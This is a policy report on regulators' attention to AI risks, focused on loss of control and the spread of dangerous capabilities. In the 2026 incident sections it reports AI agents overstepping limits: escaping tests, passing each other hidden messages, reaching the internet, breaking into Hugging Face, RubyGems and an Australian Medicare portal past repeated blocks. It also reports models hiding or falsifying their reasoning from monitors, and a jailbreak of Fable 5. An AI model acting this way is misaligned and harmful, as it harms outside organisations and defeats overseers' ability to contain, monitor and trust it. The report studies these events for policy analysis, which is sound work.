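Product news and general enthusiasm seem to compete more strongly for news space. About 60% of the articles that Allaham and colleagues downloaded reported no harm from AI. Fermiano and Goerg asked 90 journalists which AI topics the media covered most. Disinformation came first (68%) and industry breakthroughs second (51%), ahead of biased systems (39%). The journalists had chosen to take part and half had never written about AI, so this is weak evidence about the media as a whole. The ten topics in the results also did not include existential risk.

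Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them considerably more.

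This is good evidence that the two concerns don't compete much in people's minds, at least after they read a few headlines. Newspapers and regulators have less room for both. Eisensee and Strömberg found in their study of disaster relief that big stories pushed disasters off the evening news, and an official can't spend the same day on two investigations. But the two kinds of harm compete for staff less than the argument often implies, because different authorities usually handle them. Work on loss of control at the AI Office, for example, doesn't take staff from a discrimination case at a national regulator.

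### Coverage and expert concern compared

The table below combines Allaham and colleagues' news counts from six countries with Saeri and colleagues' expert rankings. The last two columns list only the five risks the experts ranked most severe and their five most common concerns.

| Risk category | Share of news articles | Most severe risks (chance of catastrophe) | Most common concerns (share of experts) |
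|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36% | Concentration of power (18%); competition (17%) | Concentration of power (24%) |
| Misuse | 33% | Weapons and cyberattacks (21%) | Weapons and cyberattacks (27%); disinformation and influence (22%) |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | None | None |
| System safety | 19% | Dangerous capabilities (22%) | Dangerous capabilities (22%) |
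| Misinformation | 19% | False information (13%) | Loss of shared reality (22%) |
| Privacy and security | 15% | None | None |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | None | None |

News coverage of AI risks matches expert concern better than we might expect from how the news covers accidents and diseases. The two most covered categories contain three of the five risks experts rate most severe, while the two least covered contain none. The clearest exception is system safety, which gets less coverage than discrimination even though it includes the risk with the highest estimated chance of catastrophe.

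The mismatch is probably greater within the categories. Experts rank misuse highly because of weapons and cyberattacks, but news coverage of misuse may be mostly about scams and fake videos. Much of the coverage of system safety is about unreliable chatbots. Existential risk gets a low share of coverage, and left-leaning American outlets publish few articles about biological weapons. Both findings suggest a mismatch within the categories, although neither study counted coverage of each of the experts' top risks separately.

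The comparison has other weaknesses. The news counts end a year before the expert survey, and both predate the events of 2026. Socioeconomic harm and system safety each contain six narrower risks, while privacy and human-computer interaction each contain two, so the larger categories have more chances to appear in an article. Showing only the top five makes small differences look large and leaves out AI pursuing its own goals, despite its roughly 17% chance of catastrophe.

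The EPA's staff could also compare risk and public concern with their agency's effort. The same comparison for AI would require counting enforcement actions by type of risk, including the many that never made the news.

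## Why do loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities draw few complaints?

Many of the cases described so far began with a complaint or a press report. A case that starts with a complaint needs five things: someone is harmed, the victim notices, the victim can tell who caused it, a law prohibits the conduct, and an authority has the power to act. The European cases against Clearview AI had nearly all of these. People learned that the company held their photographs and could point to a clear breach of the GDPR, but regulators had no way to collect their fines. Loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities usually lack several of the five.

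The AI Office keeps what it receives through its reporting tools confidential, according to the European Commission, so outsiders can't count the complaints about loss of control or the spread of dangerous capabilities. The claim that there are few is an inference from how complaints arise.

### Loss of control: nobody outside to complain

Early signs of loss of control mostly appear inside AI companies and often harm nobody. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said unreleased models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had apparently hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. When a model does this in a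 test, it doesn't injure any customers or bystanders, so nobody outside the company has a reason to complain.

Most products cause small harms before they cause large ones. A car with bad brakes injures a few people, they complain, and the regulator hears about the fault before it injures thousands. But an AI system that is slipping out of human control might do little damage before it does a great deal, particularly if it behaves well whenever it detects monitoring. Stix and colleagues describe a "strict" form of loss of control that is permanent, so a complaint would come too late to help.

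When an AI system harms an outsider, the victim may not know which company to complain about. According to *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026), independent researchers only recently discovered that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026. RubyGems could have noticed an intrusion at the time, but it couldn't have complained about OpenAI without knowing that OpenAI's agents were involved.

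The company also holds most of the evidence. When ChatGPT produced made-up details about Lukasz Olejnik's life, he could show the Polish authority the output. Someone worried about an internal model would need the company's records of the model's actions and written reasoning. Recognising a problem in those records takes technical skill, which regulators are short of.

Even AI companies may lack evidence of their systems' failures. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined whether it would become harder to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. It drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. In December, the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026)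 tracked the properties of AI systems that allow a monitor to catch them misbehaving. It reported that many of these are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. If that continues, the companies that would have to report failures will miss some of them.

Employees are best placed to complain. They can see the tests and have the skill to interpret them. Some who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits before safety. But employees have careers and colleagues to consider, and what they know may be a worrying pattern rather than a breach of any particular law.

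### Capability proliferation: the harm comes later, from someone else

Publishing a model's weights harms nobody directly, and it benefits many researchers and small companies. Suppose that a year later, a criminal removes the safeguards from a downloaded copy and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital complains about the intruder rather than the developer. Probably neither the hospital nor the developer can tell which model he used.

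Even if investigators identified the model, the developer could reply that the criminal would otherwise have used another one, which may well be true. Each new release may add only a little to what people can already download, so no single release looks like the cause, although a long series of them could give many more people dangerous abilities.

Unlike open release, theft and copying have an immediate victim, the developer. But the developer may never discover a theft, and if it does, it has a reason to keep quiet. The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) requires makers of models with systemic risk to protect them adequately against cyberattack, so a company that reports a theft may draw attention to its own breach. A company whose model a rival has copied has a stronger motive to complain, but it would probably complain about lost business, and the danger to the public might get little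 attention.

The delay between release and misuse also weakens the remedy. An order to withdraw a model doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so it will have little effect if the authority waits until someone has been harmed.

Apps that generate fake nude images, by contrast, harm the person in the picture, who often finds out and can sometimes name the app. The European Union banned such apps in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose introductory text describes the harm to victims' dignity and private life. The text also states that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate such images. The ban restricts what companies put on the market or into service, which suits a harm that begins when someone uses the product. This approach would suit loss of control much less well, because that could begin during development.

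### What the law leaves out

Privacy law covers information about identifiable people, so the GDPR applies to loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities only where personal data is involved. If an escaped AI agent copied patients' records, a data protection authority could investigate the leak, but it would have no general power to ask whether the company could still control the agent. The fact that a model could help someone design a weapon is also not grounds for restricting its publication under the GDPR.

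The AI Act comes much closer. Makers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some paperwork, but lose that exemption if their model poses systemic risk. A less capable open-weight model faces fewer requirements, even if people later adapt it for something dangerous.

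The largest gap is for research. The European Union wrote it into three provisions:

- The Act doesn't apply to AI systems or models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- It doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, although testing in real-world conditions remains covered.
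- Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that accompany its rules, says the exclusion is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The recital, reproduced by AI Act Explorer, extends the exclusion to research aimed at making a product. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the second provision as covering the main stages of training as well as experiments before deployment.

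Exempting research from the rules is reasonable in most cases, because officials would otherwise have to supervise every experiment. But the exemption works badly for loss of control, whose early signs tend to appear during research. The gap is narrower for models that companies eventually sell, since their makers must also address risks that arise during development, and the code of practice asks them to assess those risks throughout a model's life.

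The gap may be widest for models that a company never releases. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers models used only inside the company that built them. He argues that it probably does, unless the company developed and uses the model purely for scientific research. California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

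This matters more if companies start keeping their strongest models internal, as some insiders told Mills they should. That would slow proliferation as long as nobody stole the models, but it could also put the models most likely to escape control where European law is least certain to apply. Anthropic replied to Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

The duty to report incidents has a related weakness, because the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a model broke out of a test and staff stopped it within an hour, the company might have no serious incident to report, even though an inspector would want to know about it.

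### Who can complain to the AI Office

Complaint procedures leave another gap. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, anyone can complain about an AI system that the AI Office supervises, but complaints about the underlying general-purpose models go through a different channel. The table shows the main ways to alert the Office.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers |
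|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation, but not anonymously | AI systems the Office supervises, including those whose provider also made the underlying model |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model | Breaches by makers that have put their models on the EU market |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with AI companies, anonymously if they wish | Possible violations of the Act |
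| Expert alert | The Office's panel of 60 independent scientists | Models that pose a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that may qualify as having systemic risk |

None of these gives an ordinary citizen a clear way to complain about an unreleased model. Companies that build on a model are more likely to complain about missing documentation than about dangers to society, and they can't build on an unreleased model. An employee can report an internal model anonymously, but only for a possible violation, and there may be no violation if the research exemption applies.

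With few complaints to process, the AI Office's staff are freer to look for serious risks, though also freer to follow the news. Privacy authorities must deal with every complaint, but the AI Act requires authorities only to take public complaints into account, and the AI Office may investigate on its own initiative, as the European Commission's *Recital 162* explains.

### Three different problems of visibility

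People often call both risks hard to see, which can mean three things, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Sometimes the authority knows about a danger that the public doesn't. A company might, for example, confidentially tell the AI Office about alarming test results. Officials can act on such a report without public pressure, but the danger may be neglected if they wait until press coverage embarrasses them. Publishing more of what companies report would help, and so would choosing cases by a rule that doesn't depend on outside pressure.

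In other cases, a company's staff may know about a problem but the authority doesn't. It then has to find out through inspections, whistleblowers or a duty to report near misses. The AI Office has begun using its powers to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Forkast. But a company can only hand over what it has recorded. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, so better detection methods may be worth as much as more legal powers.

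Finally, an authority may lack the power to address a danger that everyone knows about. The AI Office lacked that power over general-purpose models until August 2026, and legislators fixed the problem by granting it. But no new power would fix the problem for model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Confusing these problems wastes effort. Publicity about a dangerous open-weight model won't recover the copies people have already downloaded, and it might lead more people to download it. More inspectors won't help much if the law doesn't cover the laboratory they want to inspect.

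### Famous risks without a case

Loss of control is now so well known that a lack of public awareness can't explain a lack of enforcement. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) brought the Axios story to readers of a celebrity news site on the day it appeared. When the European Commission announced its new enforcement powers in July, it listed AI acting outside human control among the risks that had recently drawn public attention. Earlier warnings about extinction also got coverage, though not as much as more familiar harms.

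But it's hard to see what complaint a worried reader of the Axios story could have filed. The sources were anonymous, the story identified no injured person, and it was mainly about models that nobody outside the companies could use. Warnings of extinction, which often name no company, give an authority even less to act on. A leak of payment details from ChatGPT got far less attention than those warnings, but it had a date, affected customers and a company with legal duties.

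The AI Office can still open a case without a complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell models in Europe, so the Office already has reason to deal with them. It can evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without waiting for a victim or first establishing a breach. If the Office is willing to start from a general worry, a story like Mills's could lead it to ask useful questions about how the companies test and contain their models. A lack of complaints would not be a good reason for never doing so.

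The incidents of summer 2026 provided some of what had been missing. AI agents had hacked outside organisations, so there were victims and named companies, and the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Experts dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents. The requests may have come when they did because regulators need a concrete event before they act, because the incidents were heavily publicised, or because the Office's powers had only just begun.

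## What did authorities do when AI agents escaped their tests in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Authorities in the United States, Australia and the EU responded. Their responses are a rare test of the selection and neglect claims, because a risk that had seldom given anyone reason to complain was suddenly in the news.

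### The incidents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in May in which agents found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise how significant it was.

Another warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test that were passing each other messages, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents regained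 internet access the next day.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test they were taking. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it didn't yet know whose (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, after an alert the day before, and announced its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). It later called the incident a "warning shot". The attack fits the EU code of practice's definition of loss of control, but it doesn't fit the stricter one in the International AI Safety Report because OpenAI shut the agents down within days of noticing them.

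OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's systems, and the earliest incidents dated from April. "Escape" describes these incidents less accurately, because Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake by the company and its testing partner had left a connection open. One model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

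The Australian breach happened while an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines, not during a cybersecurity test. The agent got past repeated blocks on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database, which dates the breach to 18 June. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) also places it in June, but AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July. June seems more likely because two of the three accounts agree on it. OpenAI didn't tell the agency that runs the portal until September.

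More cases came to light that month. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September, researchers published findings about the May attack on RubyGems, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

| Conduct and its date | When the company knew | When the public knew | When an authority acted |
|---|---|---|---|
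| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission, late May | Late May (one internal team) | 26 August | No separate action known |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, May | Unclear | 11 September | No formal step known |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 3 August (letter from 15 US states); 24 August (Alabama subpoena); by 14 October (EU information requests) |
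| Anthropic's models enter three organisations, from April | 24 July | 30 July | By 14 October (EU information requests) |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal, probably June | By September | 23 September | 23–24 September (Australian taskforce) |

### The American states

On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, demanded that it not punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop tests of this kind until it could show that they were under control (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

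The attorneys general wrote that they were relying on "public reporting" and linked to articles by Reuters, the BBC and the technology site Tom's Hardware. One category of records covers notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, a detail they quoted from the press. They acknowledged the role of news coverage as directly as the Garante did in the ChatGPT case. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Bird also complained that OpenAI's vague public response had led to "public distrust". The coverage therefore seems to have both informed the attorneys general and given them a political reason to act.

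*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that all 15 are Republicans and describes such a notice as a standard first step before litigation. The letter committed them to very little. Alabama soon went further, announcing a subpoena for OpenAI's documents on 24 August to find out whether the company broke the state's consumer-protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Those laws are an awkward fit because they mostly deal with how companies treat their customers, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell.

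Publicity about the escape doesn't fully explain why the states chose OpenAI. A coalition of attorneys general was already investigating the company on a wide range of topics in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). That was more than a month before anyone outside knew about the escape. For officials who already distrusted OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face may have been a further reason to act.

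The letter addressed only OpenAI, although Anthropic had announced its own three break-ins four days earlier. The attorneys general may have chosen OpenAI because its case was more famous, but other reasons are plausible. Hugging Face had named itself as a victim and reported the attack to the FBI, while Anthropic's victims were anonymous. OpenAI's agents had also defeated the controls meant to contain them. And the letter may have been mostly written by 30 July.

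The request to stop testing probably didn't make anyone much safer. OpenAI had blocked the test on 20 July and stopped all work on the prototype by 25 July. The attorneys general couldn't have known all of this, because the full technical report didn't come out until 26 August. Their request also covered every other internal evaluation that prompts a model to attempt advanced hacking, and developers use such evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. A short pause was reasonable, but a long one could have left OpenAI knowing less about its models' dangerous abilities.

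### Australia

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the Medicare breach on 23 September while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He also complained to Altman about how long OpenAI had taken to disclose it, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). Albanese announced a taskforce to examine whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and whether the law was adequate for such cases.

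Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the files contained aggregated statistics and no individual medical records, Xinhua reported. Officials had reason to look further, since early reports said the agent might have compromised three other government systems. Still, the breach reached the prime minister and was mentioned in a UN speech, while no authority is known to have taken any formal step over the attack on RubyGems. Authorities probably responded differently in large part because the health statistics were on a government system.

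Australia is also the only case in which officials clearly knew before the public did. The agency that runs the portal learned of the breach from OpenAI earlier in September, and Albanese broke the news himself, so press coverage neither alerted the government nor forced it to respond. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported on emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra, yet the government announced the taskforce only when it announced the breach. Officials may have needed some weeks to establish the facts, or they may have seen little point in a taskforce the public didn't know about.

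### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. Sources disagree on when it first used them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers in their dealings with the Office, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. A trade site gives 29 August. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), published on 9 September, dates them to that week, perhaps because the Commission had just confirmed them in an interview. The 24 August date is the most credible because it comes from someone close to the recipients and was a Monday, whereas 29 August was a Saturday.

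The Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and transparency. It asked selected developers of the most advanced models about security, including how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned in August. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the Office, and the Commission said it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, likewise said that the requests left out some developers because of earlier dialogue. But *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the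 most advanced models around the world. That description would naturally include OpenAI and Anthropic.

The sources agree more about what happened next. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent each company a formal request. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported this on 14 October, and later coverage also dates the requests to that month. Most likely, the Office relied on informal cooperation with the two companies through the summer and began using its formal powers in the first half of October. The two companies may also have received the general questions in August.

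In between, the Commission's public tone had hardened. On 7 September, it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the Austrian wiki, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the report had arrived. When a journalist asked him about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, he replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and said the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls when discussing a particular incident. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

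The European Commission then called a special meeting of the AI Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts for 9 October. The panel discussed loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Only the first topic involved victims or an incident that an outsider could have complained about, so the meeting is some evidence that a news event can lead officials to consider related risks that are not in the news.

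*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. Officials had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. Some reports in October had called these requests an investigation, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, orders or fines over the escapes.

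### Does the AI Act apply to a test?

The Office may have no power over these incidents. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release covers the escapes. Their argument is strongest for OpenAI's prototype, which the company kept internal and never planned to release.

According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans make the opposing argument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both companies sell advanced models in Europe, so their duty to assess risk extends to development. If a company's test agents can reach the internet for weeks without the right people noticing, the company arguably assessed those dangers poorly. The Office could then pursue the company over its risk management without claiming authority over the test itself.

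The answer may differ from model to model. The prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data into a public dataset. Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal test model, so the Office might need to establish whether each was on the market when Anthropic tested it. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase seems to mean planned trials outside a laboratory, so it probably doesn't describe these incidents, even though agents attacked a real company.

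The duties on model makers have applied since August 2025, but the Office's enforcement powers began only after the attack on Hugging Face and at least the earliest of Anthropic's incidents. The companies may therefore also dispute whether it can fine them for what they did before those powers began.

The Commission's argument seems better for public safety, but it would stretch the meaning of a text that legislators wrote to keep regulators out of research, and a court might well reject it. The Garante lost its case against OpenAI on jurisdiction alone, and a case about the escapes could end similarly.

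### Publicity or the calendar?

Every known action came after a company or government had disclosed an incident, and no authority acted on what OpenAI's agents did in May until months later, if at all. This timing is weaker evidence that publicity drives enforcement than it seems, because there's no sign that any authority knew about the May activity. Even officials indifferent to publicity wouldn't have acted on something they didn't know about. The timing shows that authorities depended on disclosure for information, but not that they responded to public pressure.

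To separate the two, we would need cases in which officials knew about an incident and the public didn't. The Medicare breach is one, but it lasted only a few weeks. The Austrian wiki might be another, since OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about it weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. If the AI Office already had the incident report during those weeks, its silence until the story broke would suggest that it was waiting for publicity, or at least that publicity affected what it was willing to say. If the report arrived on 6 September, the office's earlier silence needs no explanation. The Commission has refused to say when the report arrived, so we don't know which is true.

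The EU's legal calendar is a serious alternative explanation for its requests. The Office could not have sent a formal request before 2 August. The regulation that sets out how the Commission evaluates models and opens proceedings took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The first requests went out two weeks later. A new authority would very likely have begun with a round of questions like this even if there had been no incidents that summer.

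The content of the August requests supports this. The Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, which is unrelated to escaped agents, and most of those companies had not been in the news for losing control of an AI system. If the Office had been following the headlines, it would have started with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it seems to have left them until later because it was already talking to them. The summer's events may have influenced the security questions, which Virkkunen said cover whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. But the Act already required the makers of the most capable models to keep them secure, so the Office had reason to ask anyway.

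The incidents very probably caused all of these actions. The calendar can't explain what happened in October, because the formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned specific break-ins, as would the investigations that Bloomberg expects. The Scientific Panel's special meeting was also at least partly a response to incidents. The EU's calendar doesn't apply to Alabama or Australia, and the states relied openly on press coverage of the incidents.

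It's less clear that the volume of coverage mattered in Brussels. The Office first asked for documents voluntarily, and made formal requests about 12 weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Italy, by contrast, suspended ChatGPT ten days after a much smaller failure. The Office's slower escalation looks more like ordinary supervision than a reaction to alarm, although its doubtful legal position may also have made it cautious.

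The attack on Hugging Face was also a poor test of the selection claim because it was so large. Like the biggest disasters in Eisensee and Strömberg's study, it would probably have drawn an official response even with little press coverage. The smaller cases, RubyGems and the Austrian wiki, may be more revealing. They got some press attention and a stern comment from the Commission but no publicly known formal step, roughly as we'd expect if officials were sorting cases by severity.

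### What the authorities missed

These events count against the strongest form of the neglect claim. Authorities on three continents took up loss of control within weeks of learning about it, and the AI Office asked about containment at companies that had reported no escapes. An obscure risk can evidently gain attention very quickly once someone gets hurt.

But the authorities acted too late to prevent the most harm. Between late May and early July, OpenAI had several warnings that its agents were getting around their restrictions, and it concedes in its technical report that some of these could have triggered an earlier response. Someone who understood the alert and had the authority to halt the tests on 27 June might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. No outside official could have done that, because the AI Office didn't yet have its powers, and the states and Australia had no routine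 access to OpenAI's tests. The authorities' lack of information and legal power explains this failure better than their attention to other headlines.

Authorities have also responded mainly to companies that disclosed something. The public knows about Anthropic's three incidents because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. It may now face a formal investigation as a result, while a developer that never searched would have nothing to report and no journalists asking about it. Anthropic urged other developers to do similar reviews. Authorities could require these reviews of every company that runs such tests, which would add little work for honest companies and remove the advantage of not looking.

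## Has action against the spread of dangerous capabilities followed the risk?

A few weeks before the agents' escapes became public, the United States took its most forceful known action over the other hidden risk, capability proliferation. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the AI models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the department lifted the order on 30 June. The order responded to a real danger, but it applied to two of the most publicised AI models in the world and addressed only one of the ways dangerous capabilities spread.

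### Five routes

A developer can publish a model's weights, or a thief can copy them. A rival can train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Smugglers can supply restricted chips to people who want to train or run powerful models. Criminals can use an ordinary commercial model if its safeguards are weak.

| Route | Who can act | Main public action |
|---|---|---|
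| Published weights | EU AI Office, for the most capable models; US Commerce Department, through trade restrictions; Chinese government, over Chinese developers | US officials considered restrictions on Chinese models in 2025 but dropped them |
| Theft | US prosecutors; AI Office, which can require better security | US indictment of a former Google engineer in 2024; AI Office questions about model theft in 2026 |
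| Distillation | US security agencies, which can warn companies; Commerce, through trade restrictions | Advisory naming six Chinese companies in September 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | Commerce; US prosecutors | Prosecutions of smugglers |
| Access with weak safeguards | AI Office; Commerce, though lawyers dispute its powers | Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5; request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 |

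### The order against Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to a small group of companies so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The model could find unknown flaws and combine them into working attacks, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released on 9 June, shared one underlying model. Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking.

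Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June, though he said other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

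The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 pm. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had blocked access for all users.

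Lutnick's letter didn't mention cybersecurity, Gizmodo reported, so the government's reasons come mostly from officials who spoke to journalists. They said the jailbreak exposed parts of Mythos that threatened national security. One said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). A senior official complained that Anthropic hadn't taken the request for a fix seriously enough, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

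Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further reason for the limits, the suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop almost every new release. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

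Further tests supported Anthropic's argument about the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

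*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Commerce let more than a hundred companies and some government agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later, Commerce lifted the order entirely. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releases. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the order but gave no criteria for doing so and no route of appeal.

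### A doubtful legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concern particular customers, but this one covered nearly everyone who isn't American.

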